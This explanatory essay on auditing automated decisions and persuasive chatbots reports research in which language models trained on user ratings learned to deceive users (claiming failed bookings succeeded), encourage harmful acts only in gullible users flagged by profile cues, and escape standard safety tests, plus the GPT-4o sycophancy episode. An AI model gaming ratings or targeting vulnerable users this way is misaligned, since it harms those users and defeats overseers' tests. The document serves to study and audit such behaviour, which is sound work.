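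Ranking by risk can even do worse than a lottery. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, studied an experiment in which community colleges in New York sent randomly chosen students texts and emails about renewing their financial aid. The two rounds covered more than 53,000 students. The reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline by 6.4 percentage points in 2017 and 12.1 points in 2018. Athey and colleagues then used the 2017 data to estimate what would have happened if the colleges had reminded only half of the students:

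| Which half gets reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Largest predicted effect, from a simple model based on each student's chance of applying anyway | About 75% |
| Largest predicted effect, from a flexible machine-learning model | About 68% |
| A random half | 50% |
| Least likely to apply without a reminder | Under a third |

A text message probably does little for a student who has dropped out or is far from applying, and works best on those who are already close. A benefits programme that ranks people by their response to a cheap intervention can therefore pass over those in the worst position, because they need more than a reminder. Athey and colleagues suggest developing different messages for students who respond weakly. An auditor should check whether the people a system passes over get other help, and whether the outcome it predicts matters to them. In this case the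 outcome was only meeting a non-binding deadline.

### How silence makes decisions look accurate

Suppose the lender uses software to handle requests for refunds of wrongly charged fees, and counts a refusal as correct unless the customer gets it overturned. The software refuses 100 requests from vulnerable customers and 100 from others, and 30 refusals in each group are wrong. Among those wrongly refused, 10% of the vulnerable customers and 60% of the others appeal. All of these appeals succeed, and nobody else appeals.

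| Group | Refusals | Wrong refusals | Overturned | Apparent accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 100 | 30 | 3 | 97% | 70% |
| Others | 100 | 30 | 18 | 82% | 70% |

The software makes equally many mistakes in both groups but looks much better at judging vulnerable people. In general, if appeals against correct decisions fail,

```
share of decisions that stand = 1 − e × a × s
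```

where e is the share of decisions that are wrong, a is the share of wronged people who appeal, and s is the chance that such an appeal succeeds. An optimizer can raise this number by making fewer mistakes or by making them about people who won't appeal. The second way can pay better. If half of the refusals in one group are wrong but only 10% of the wronged people appeal, 95% of refusals stand. If 20% are wrong in another group and 60% of the wronged people appeal, only 88% stand.

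Software trained on these records can learn the pattern without any measure of vulnerability. If refusals were spread evenly over the lender's 1,000 customers, the rates in the table imply that about 94% of refusals to people with the late-night flag would stand, compared with 83% of the rest. A model that treats refusals as correct unless they are overturned would learn to associate late-night activity with invalid requests. It would then refuse more of these requests, and the refusals that went unchallenged would also be counted as correct.

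### Tax audits by letter

The Earned Income Tax Credit pays low-income American workers an average of about $2,400 a year. To check a claim, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) usually writes to the claimant, asks for documents and withholds the credit until the audit ends. Hood (2026) reports in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that tax audits fall mostly on the richest and the poorest taxpayers, but the two groups have very different experiences. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, writes in *Low-Income Taxpayers Encounter Communication Barriers That Hinder Correspondence Audit Resolution* that if a taxpayer doesn't answer, software can take a mail audit from the first letter to closure without any examiner, and the IRS then disallows the credit.

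In the 2019 fiscal year, the IRS closed 35% of its mail audits of people with incomes under $50,000 without receiving a response. In about 14% of those cases, the post office had returned the first letter as undeliverable, so roughly 1 in 20 of all these audits may have ended without the taxpayer knowing. Only 3% of the low-income people under audit had professional help, and the IRS answered only 392,000 of the 1.1 million calls to its telephone line for questions. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *EITC Audits Will Once Again Begin* cites a 2007 study in which more than a quarter of the people who received an audit notice did not realize from it that they were being audited. Eligibility is also hard to document. A parent may have to prove where a child lived, for instance, which is difficult for families who move often or share custody.

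The IRS records a "no-change rate", the share of audits that leave the tax bill as it was. A low rate normally suggests that the agency is good at picking faulty returns. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) gives the rates in the first two columns below. The last column shows how many of the audited returns could have been right, if the IRS decided every answered case correctly:

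| Income and fiscal year | No change | No response | Returns that could have been right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000, 2023 | 11.6% | 47.2% | 11.6% to 58.8% |
| Under $50,000, 2025 | 2.9% | 64.3% | 2.9% to 67.2% |
| $10 million or more, 2025 | 38.3% | 0.4% | 38.3% to 38.7% |

By the official measure, audits of low-income people became four times as accurate in two years, but the upper bound on mistaken selections also rose. The range of possible mistaken selections is very narrow for the richest taxpayers because nearly all of them respond to audits.

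Non-response explains only part of the improvement. Among low-income people who responded, the no-change rate fell from about 22% to 8%. If it had stayed at 22%, the rise in non-response alone would have lowered the overall rate from 11.6% to 7.8%, a little under half of the actual fall. The rest could be due to better selection, or to more people with valid claims giving up. The National Taxpayer Advocate warns that the IRS must make sure it is choosing stronger cases and not people who are unlikely to respond. This is a warning about a risk, and the AI selection tools named in the report target hedge funds, large partnerships and similar entities. Still, any optimizer set to minimize the no-change rate would be rewarded for selecting people who don't respond.

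Critics also see an incentive for the IRS to audit poor people by mail. Procedurally Taxing's *How Did We Get Here?* suggests that these audits let the agency report more audits at very low cost. Examiners spent an average of 1.2 hours on each such audit in 2025, compared with 117 hours on a field audit of someone with an income of $10 million or more. Taxgirl (2026) reports that the extra tax proposed in mail audits rose from $6 billion to $7.7 billion in 2025, while the amount from field audits has fallen since 2023. Those totals cover taxpayers of all incomes and don't show how much of the increase came from people who never replied.

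The government has a good reason to check these claims. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that 26.5% of refundable credit payments, about $28.1 billion, were improper in 2025. Some people presumably stay silent because they know their claim is invalid, so silence isn't evidence of a valid claim either. Nobody knows how many of the 64.3% had valid claims.

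Tax Court cases can't show how often mail audits wrongly deny credits overall, because people who manage to file a petition are unlike those who never open the audit letter. Mail audits produced 17,700 of the 24,700 petitions to the US Tax Court in 2019. Judges tried only about 1% of all petitions, and officials settled 68%. MacNabb (2012), in *Study of Tax Court Cases in Which the IRS Conceded*, examined cases where the IRS eventually accepted that the claimant was entitled to the credit, and found that it rarely conceded because of the risk of losing in court. The original decisions in those cases were probably wrong.

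An audit may also affect people after it ends. Guyton, Leibel and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners*, used random variation in who was selected for audit and found that audited people were less likely to claim the Earned Income Tax Credit in later years. This drop is a success if their claims were invalid and a serious harm if they were entitled to the money, so an auditor would have to establish eligibility to tell which it was.

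Reform has been modest. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Correspondence Audits* records that the IRS refused to give each taxpayer who responds a named examiner with a direct phone number, arguing that mail audits are efficient. In late 2025 Congress required clearer notices when the IRS corrects arithmetic and similar errors, but those notices are separate from audit letters. The House has also passed a bill that would let Tax Court judges excuse a missed deadline for good cause, such as a medical emergency, though it would not help people who never try to object.

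### Insurance denials that few patients appeal

In 2018 the inspector general of the US health department examined Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers cover older and disabled people. Between 2014 and 2016, patients and their doctors appealed about 1% of denials, and the insurers reversed about 75% of those. These figures don't establish how many denials were wrong, because about 99% were never appealed. If the appeals were decided correctly, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.75%, if every unappealed denial was right, to 99.75%, if every one was wrong. The same figures would let an insurer claim that more than 99% of its denials stood and a critic claim that three quarters were wrong.

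In a case against UnitedHealth over software that predicts how long patients need care after leaving hospital, the plaintiffs allege an error rate of 90%, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. This inference is a mistake because, by their own account, only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those cases may not represent the rest. UnitedHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal court let breach-of-contract claims proceed, and these do not depend on the 90% figure.

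Discrimination law offers another route if the people wrongly refused belong to a protected group. Swisher cites *Huskey v. State Farm*, in which a federal court in 2023 allowed a disparate-impact claim to proceed, alleging that software for processing home-insurance claims produced significant racial disparities. Comparing groups can show that one fares worse, but not how many refusals are wrong in either group.

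A 2024 federal rule requires Medicare Advantage insurers, among others, to publish yearly figures on requests for advance approval of treatment, starting in 2026. They must report how many requests they deny and how many they approve after an appeal. The figures help identify unusual insurers, but a regulator who rewarded a low reversal rate would reward insurers whose patients don't appeal.

### When spending stands in for need

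In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) describe a better-known health care failure with a different cause. The software they studied chose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs and treating those costs as a measure of need. Black patients had cost less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so they got lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Swisher describes a 2024 federal rule against discrimination by such tools as a response to this problem.

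The software's target variable would have been wrong even if every patient had complained. Obermeyer and colleagues could show this by comparing the scores with other health records, such as the number of chronic illnesses, and the developer could fix it by predicting health instead of cost. With uncontested refusals, the intended target, whether the decision was correct, may be sensible. But the true answer is missing for people who did not object, and renaming the target does not supply it. Both failures mistake a lack of access for a good outcome, whether that is health in a patient who can't get to a doctor or satisfaction in a claimant who can't manage an appeal.

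### Finding the mistakes that nobody reported

The most direct test is to review a random sample of uncontested decisions. The same inspector general came close to this in a 2022 report, which reviewed a random sample of 250 refusals of advance approval from one week in June 2019. The sample included some refusals that insurers later reversed, often after an appeal or dispute. The report found that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample covers a different period and a narrower set of decisions than the appeal figures, but it suggests how misleading both of the earlier extremes were.

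An auditor who samples only uncontested decisions has to add back the mistakes that appeals have already corrected. In the refund example, 27 of the 97 uncontested refusals to vulnerable customers are wrong (28%), compared with 12 of the 82 to other customers (15%). The software's true error rate is 30% in both groups, but appeals have removed most of the mistaken refusals to other customers and few of those to vulnerable customers. The gap reflects who gets mistakes corrected, which may be what the auditor wants to know, but it is not evidence that the software makes more mistakes about vulnerable people.

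Review works best when the file contains the evidence, as an insurer's file usually does because it includes medical records. A taxpayer who never answered has sent nothing, so a reviewer who reads only the file will always agree with the refusal. To check it, the reviewer would have to contact the family or get its permission to obtain school and medical records. Some people still can't be reached, and for them the auditor can only report bounds on how many were wrongly refused.

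**Assisted appeals** avoid part of this problem. The auditor offers a random half of the people refused an adviser who gathers documents and files the appeal, and compares how many refusals are overturned in each half. Suppose that in the refund example, 80% of wrongly refused people in both groups appeal when they have this help:

| Group | Overturned without help | Overturned with help | Difference |
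|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 3% | 24% | 21 points |
| Others | 18% | 24% | 6 points |

The difference measures how many refusals stand only because people lack help, and it is much larger for vulnerable customers. If appeals succeed only when the refusal was wrong, the error rate is at least 24%. But a skilled adviser may win some weak cases, and an agency may give in to save time, so an independent reviewer should check a sample of the reversals. Free tax clinics cannot represent everyone, so a lottery is a reasonable way to distribute scarce help, though leaving half of the people without an adviser may seem unfair.

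Neither test shows whether the system applies a lower standard of proof to people who won't object. The auditor can check this by comparing marginal refusals, those that only just crossed the threshold. If careful review finds that 60% of the marginal refusals to vulnerable customers were wrong, against 40% of those to others, the system is in effect refusing vulnerable people on less evidence. Averages over all refusals can't show this, because one group may have more clear-cut cases. For the same reason, the 38.3% no-change rate among the richest taxpayers does not prove that the IRS selects them on weaker grounds.

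This comparison needs the system's scores and enough cases near the threshold, and its result applies only to cases near the threshold. The auditor must also take the outcomes from independent review. If the auditor instead judged marginal refusals by whether they stood, refusals that vulnerable customers did not challenge would again count as correct.

The same design can examine people whom a system passes over. An auditor of the debt-advice scheme could compare customers who just got a place with those who just missed one, to estimate how much a place helped customers near the threshold. The auditor would learn little from this about the 40 vulnerable customers without the flag if their scores were far below the threshold. Giving a few places by lottery to people with low scores would show whether the scheme is missing anyone it could help.

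## Auditing conversational AI that persuades

Suppose the lender stops sending offers and instead gives all 1,000 customers access to a chatbot. The auditor no longer has a list of recipients to check, but the chatbot can still single out vulnerable people by answering them differently. It might describe the loan honestly to most customers and tell the frightened ones that borrowing will solve their problems. To detect this, the auditor has to compare what the chatbot tells different customers.

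### A chatbot trained on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave the first demonstration that training on user ratings can produce this behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training, and repeated four steps:

1. The model replies to thousands of simulated users.
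2. A second language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes replies of the first kind more likely and replies of the second kind less likely.

Within a few rounds, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. It also told users that failed ticket bookings had gone through, because they could not see the error and disliked hearing about it. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

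In these runs every simulated user rewarded such replies. To make the therapy conversations more realistic, Williams and colleagues made only some of the users "gameable", meaning that they rated harmful encouragement highly. The chatbot was given a profile of each user, presented as its memory of them, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give everyone else proper advice.

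The trained model also received two almost identical user profiles that differed only in character traits. It encouraged the gullible user and gave the other sensible advice. This is a single example and not a measured rate, but nothing else about the user can explain the difference.

Ordinary safety tests often missed the change. On two standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language, the models often scored about the same as before training, even when all users were gameable. When 2% of users were gameable, the differences disappeared. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful replies, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

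### How the model recognizes the people to target

Some arithmetic shows why ratings can favour targeting such a small group. Suppose a harmful reply raises the chance of a thumbs-up by 40 percentage points with a gameable user and lowers it by 30 points with anyone else. If p is the probability that a user is gameable, given what the chatbot can see, a harmful reply pays when

```
0.40 × p > 0.30 × (1 − p),   that is, when p is above about 0.43
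```

With 2% gameable users, giving everyone harmful replies would lower approval by 28.6 points, while giving them only to the gameable users would raise it by 0.8 points. To raise approval by targeting these users, the chatbot needs a cue that is at least 37 times as common among them as among others, and the profile supplied one.

A model can also identify vulnerable users from a cue unrelated to vulnerability. In one variant, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target gullible ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that a model may at first be extra careful with users it knows are gullible. Colour has the same role here as the late-night flag in the loan example.

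In another variant, gameable users and other users began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It made many mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

In these variants, however, half of all users were gameable. With that proportion and the invented figures above, harmful replies would raise the average rating even without a cue. If the same error rates held in a population with 2% gameable users, 93% of the harmful conversations would be with people who dislike harmful replies, and their ratings would train the model away from giving them. The experiment therefore shows that training can target a 2% minority when a profile identifies its members. It is less clear that this would happen if the chatbot had to recognize such a small group from conversation alone.

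### What real users add

Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some users reward harmful replies, so the experiment shows how training responds to such users but doesn't measure how common they are. They accept this but argue that a small minority is enough. They also concluded that repeating the experiment with real people would be costly and possibly unethical.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later tested parts of the argument on real users. Meta trained a chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, heart symbols that people can attach to a message. In a live randomized test, the version that gave most weight to these reactions received 28% more of them, with the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot also began to say goodbye too early, because people often leave a heart at the end of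 a conversation. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Real feedback can therefore teach a chatbot to pursue the rating itself, but the study did not measure vulnerability. Lonely people may use a companion chatbot more than others do, but that would not show that the chatbot treats them differently.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (*PRISM-X*, 2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk to four models without knowing which was which. Two of the models had been trained on ratings that these people and others gave two years earlier. Participants preferred both to an ordinary model, though the training had made the two models more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. So real people reward some of the traits that worried Williams and colleagues, at least in the short term.

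The study also used GPT-4o to simulate each participant in the same experiment. These simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the right order, but they predicted individual judgements poorly, chose different topics and were much more alike than the real participants. This is a serious weakness in an audit of vulnerability, which depends on a few people responding differently from the rest. Simulated users can help auditors find out what a chatbot might do, but auditors need real users to learn how often that behaviour matters.

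### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

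OpenAI's checks also failed to catch the update's sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

The episode supports the first half of the argument, that user ratings can push a widely used chatbot towards harmful agreement without the usual tests detecting it. It does not show that training singled out vulnerable people. OpenAI published no comparison of how the update treated different kinds of user. It also made several changes at once, so the effect of the ratings alone is unknown. The flattery seems to have been general, which probably helped the company catch it within days. A model that flattered only 2% of users would have drawn far fewer complaints.

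OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this was common. This deserves a follow-up because a memory profile allowed the model to identify its targets in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

### Vulnerability and approval on Claude.ai

The best figures on how often vulnerable people use such a system come from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The study also looked for conversations with the potential to disempower users by distorting their beliefs, replacing their moral judgement or making personal decisions for them. Claude sometimes confirmed a user's belief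 in an elaborate conspiracy against them, for example. The most common severe form was distortion of beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations. Potential disempowerment was more frequent among more vulnerable users.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings that reward exploitation could produce this pattern, but so could differences in how readily users give a thumbs-up. Suppose people who ask Claude to confirm a suspicion about their partner give a thumbs-up 80% of the time whatever it answers, compared with 70% for everybody else. Conversations in which Claude confirms the suspicion will then score above average, although nobody prefers that reply. To rule this out, Anthropic would need ratings of different replies to the same request, which Sharma and colleagues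 note they don't have.

The link between vulnerability and disempowerment is also ambiguous. People in a crisis may ask for more decisions and verdicts, and Claude may answer them as it would anyone else who asked. The classifier rated vulnerability from the whole transcript, including any distress that Claude's replies had caused. The approval figures combine vulnerable users with everyone else.

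There is also no evidence that training caused the pattern. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude. Claude wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model selected among them. The share of disempowering answers changed little when the preference model had more replies to select from. This particular preference model thus seems neither to strongly encourage nor to strongly discourage such answers, but the test did not compare vulnerable users with others.

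Users' approval ratings were far below average when they had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. This is a risk for anyone who trains on the ratings, because users can only mark down harms they have noticed.

### Manipulative language and its effects

Some auditors might prefer to count manipulative phrases in a chatbot's replies, which requires no data about users. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether such phrases predict successful persuasion. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants stated a view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. They then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to change or strengthen that view, or read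 cards arguing for one side. Afterwards they stated their view again and decided whether to commit part of their payment to it.

Both versions of Gemini had the same goal, but one was also instructed to use manipulative tactics such as fear, guilt and false urgency. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, where they appeared in 30.3% of the instructed version's replies and 8.8% of the other's. Yet both versions changed policy views and actions about equally often. The instructed version did somewhat better on one measure for investments and one for supplements.

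Results for individual tactics were also mixed. Participants moved less towards the chatbot's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it disparaged other people or encouraged participants to doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and Gemini may, for example, have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting. To estimate how much of the effect passed through fear, an auditor would need the mediation formula, which relies on strong assumptions.

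Akbulut and colleagues did not measure vulnerability. They asked participants about their trust in AI and their skill in using it, but only after the conversation, and they left the exploitation of vulnerable populations to future work. Their averages could hide a large effect on a small group. Suppose 20% of participants are vulnerable, and manipulative tactics raise their chance of changing their minds from 20% to 36% but lower everyone else's from 20% to 16%. The average stays at 20%, but a chatbot that used the tactics only on vulnerable people would persuade many more of them than it would without the tactics.

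### Whether personal information makes a chatbot more persuasive

Evidence on personalized persuasion is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and others in which messages written for a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than general ones. They also cite large experiments by Hackenburg and others (2025), in which personalization had only small effects and factual detail mattered much more. The results may differ partly because the studies personalized messages in different ways.

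In PRISM-X, a model that had learned each participant's own preferences did only slightly better than one trained on everybody's ratings together. But the experiment measured what people liked, not what persuaded them, and it was too small to reveal much about rare groups. A sample of 530 people would include about 11 members of a 2% minority and perhaps two people with a vulnerability that affects 1 in 300. A chatbot could exploit such a minority without a detailed portrait of every user if it had one reliable cue for recognizing the group's members and a different way of answering them.

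Other recent experiments do show that chatbots can influence people. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports a study of 120 people in which appeals to authority had the strongest effect, which also faded most slowly. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot a harmful hidden objective and tested it on 488 people, half of whom saw live warnings that named its tactics and possible motives. The beliefs of users who saw the warnings moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of users who didn't.

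Auditors could also use such warnings as a test. If a warning removes most of a chatbot's influence, users were probably not relying on the strength of its arguments, though a warning may also make people distrust good advice. Auditors would have to report results separately for vulnerable users, who may find it harder to act on a warning.

### Why random sampling is weak

The obvious way to audit a chatbot is to read a random sample of its conversations. If a share p of conversations involves the affected group, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one is

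```
1 − (1 − p)^n
so a 95% chance needs   n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p)
```

| Share of conversations affected | Sample for a 95% chance of one | Sample expected to contain 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 300 | 898 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 8,986 | 150,000 |

The last row applies if 1 in 300 conversations involves a severely vulnerable person and the chatbot exploits the person in a tenth of those conversations. A single example proves little, because chatbots occasionally give anyone a bad answer. The auditor needs enough cases to show that vulnerable people get bad answers at a higher rate than other people. The formula treats conversations as independent, so an auditor who draws many conversations from the same few heavy users will need a larger sample.

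Even large product tests can miss an effect on a small group. In Meta's test, each version of the chatbot answered at least a million messages, and Love reactions rose from about 0.1% of messages to 0.128%, or from 1,000 to 1,280 per million. If 1 in 300 messages came from severely vulnerable people, they would account for only about 3 of the original 1,000 reactions. Tripling their reaction rate would add roughly 7 reactions, too few to notice in an overall increase of 280.

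Better methods look for the affected group directly, but they need more access:

| Method | What it can establish | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-user tests | Whether a sign of vulnerability changes the reply | Queries to the deployed model, with its memory and hidden instructions |
| Sampling by risk group | Whether real vulnerable users get worse replies | Conversation logs and a way to identify the group |
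| Inspecting training conversations | Whether ratings rewarded exploitation | Rated conversations, training scores and earlier versions of the model |

### Matched-user tests

A matched-user test measures whether a chatbot treats users differently when they seem vulnerable. The auditor writes pairs of conversations that make the same request and contain the same facts, except that one includes a sign of vulnerability. For example, two customers might ask a lender's chatbot whether to borrow for a car repair, and one might add that they have not slept for days and have nobody to talk to. Because the chatbot's answers vary, the auditor submits each version many times and counts how often the chatbot pushes the loan or hides its cost in response to each.

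If the firm also supplies the model as it was before it learned from ratings, the auditor can estimate what that training changed. Invented results for the lender might look like this:

| Version of the chatbot | Pushes the loan: distressed customer | Pushes the loan: other customer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on ratings | 12% | 10% | 2 points |
| After training on ratings | 45% | 11% | 34 points |

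Training added 32 points to the difference. With 200 replies in each of the four cells, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. If 1 in 300 customers were distressed, the overall rate after training would be 11.1%, barely above the rate for other customers. A random sample would need about 60,000 conversations to include 200 distressed customers.

This design can show that the ratings caused the change only if nothing else in training differed between the two versions. The GPT-4o update changed several things. OpenAI could have trained one version with the thumbs data and one without it, and tested both.

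A reply can differ without being worse. Someone in a crisis may need a gentler answer or a helpline number, and Sharma and colleagues consider immediate safety more important than independence for such users. The auditor should therefore count specific harmful acts, such as hiding a cost or discouraging someone from asking a friend, as well as measuring how much the two replies differ.

Scoring can also make a chatbot appear to treat users differently when it does not. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) scores the same answers from real conversations with and without information about the user. With that information, the scoring instructions allow a score one point lower if the user is highly vulnerable and one point higher if the user has strong resources, so scores for the same answer could differ by two points. This makes sense for judging safety, because the same advice may be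 more dangerous for one person than for another, but the difference in scores cannot show that the chatbot treated them differently.

Williams and colleagues found that in milder cases, such as overspending, the language model that judged harm labeled encouragement as harmful only when its input showed that the user was gullible. A matched-user test should therefore hide from the judge which version of the user received the reply.

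The method's main weakness is that it tests only the cues the auditor thinks of. An auditor who tried gullible and independent users would have missed a model that had learned to look for people who like red. Some models may also need several exchanges to recognize a target, as in the variant with identical openings. The auditor then has to script or simulate the user's later messages, and the two conversations become less closely matched as the chatbot's replies steer them apart.

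### Sampling by risk group

Real conversations can reveal cues that nobody thought to test. To find enough of these cues, the auditor uses a classifier to flag users who may be vulnerable and reads more of their conversations than a random sample would include. Suppose there are 300,000 conversations, 1,000 of them with severely vulnerable people. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 900 conversations with severely vulnerable people and 2,990 others. About 23% of the flagged conversations involve a severely vulnerable person, compared with 0.33% of all conversations.

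The auditor should also read some unflagged conversations, because the 100 people the classifier missed may be the ones who hide their distress. To estimate rates for all users, the auditor has to weight each conversation according to its chance of selection. Otherwise the flagged conversations will dominate the result.

Auditing each kind of vulnerability separately helps show which users are most at risk. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) tested chatbots with simulated users who had different conditions. Among these users, worrying replies were most common for those with psychosis or mania, less common for those with depression or insecure attachment, and least common for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Users without a condition got fewer worrying replies than vulnerable users did. An average over all the conditions would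 understate the danger to someone with psychosis.

But people with psychosis presumably say different things to a chatbot, so the gap may come from their requests. To check, the auditor can take real opening messages from the risk group, with permission, remove the signs of vulnerability, and submit both versions to the model. This combines realistic cues with the control of a matched-user test. As with the lender's emotional message, the auditor should classify people by what they wrote before the chatbot replied.

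To test whether the new model's higher approval relies on vulnerable users, the company could run a randomized holdout like the one for the two lenders, with some users keeping the old model. A sharp rise in approval among vulnerable people, with hardly any among others, would show that it does. The company should run matched-user tests first, so that it does not expose people in a crisis to a model it already has reason to think harmful.

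### Inspecting the training conversations

Williams and colleagues recommend examining the model's replies to the kinds of conversation used in its training, because other conversations may lack the cue that triggers the harmful behaviour. They point out that only the company training the model can do this. An outside auditor would need the company's permission or a regulator's order.

Searching only for obviously harmful conversations is not enough. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, language models used as judges recognized open encouragement of drug use or violence but often missed subtler steering. When the researchers removed every conversation a judge had flagged, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead talked users out of booking. In the therapy conversations, the model could still learn harmful replies from borderline examples the judge had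 not flagged.

The auditor can learn more by examining what the training rewards. Many companies train a separate reward model to predict users' reactions, then use its scores to train the chatbot. The auditor could take pairs of conversations that match except for whether the user seems distressed, add an honest reply and a flattering one to each conversation, and compare the scores. If the flattering reply's advantage were much larger when the user seemed distressed, the training would favour exploiting distress, and the company would know this before training the chatbot on those scores.

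Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions. Han and colleagues also found that the model sometimes penalized justified refusals, because people rarely give a Love reaction when a chatbot refuses a request. A reward model that predicts reactions well on average may still be wrong about a rare group, so the auditor should check its predictions against real ratings from vulnerable users.

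The chatbot's own explanations are weaker evidence. When Williams and colleagues let their model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Probes of the model's internal activations might reveal whether it had classified the user as gullible, but not what the ratings had rewarded. The auditor needs the rated conversations to learn that, and companies may delete them. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, so Sharma and colleagues could look back over a year of ratings but could study only one week of ordinary use.
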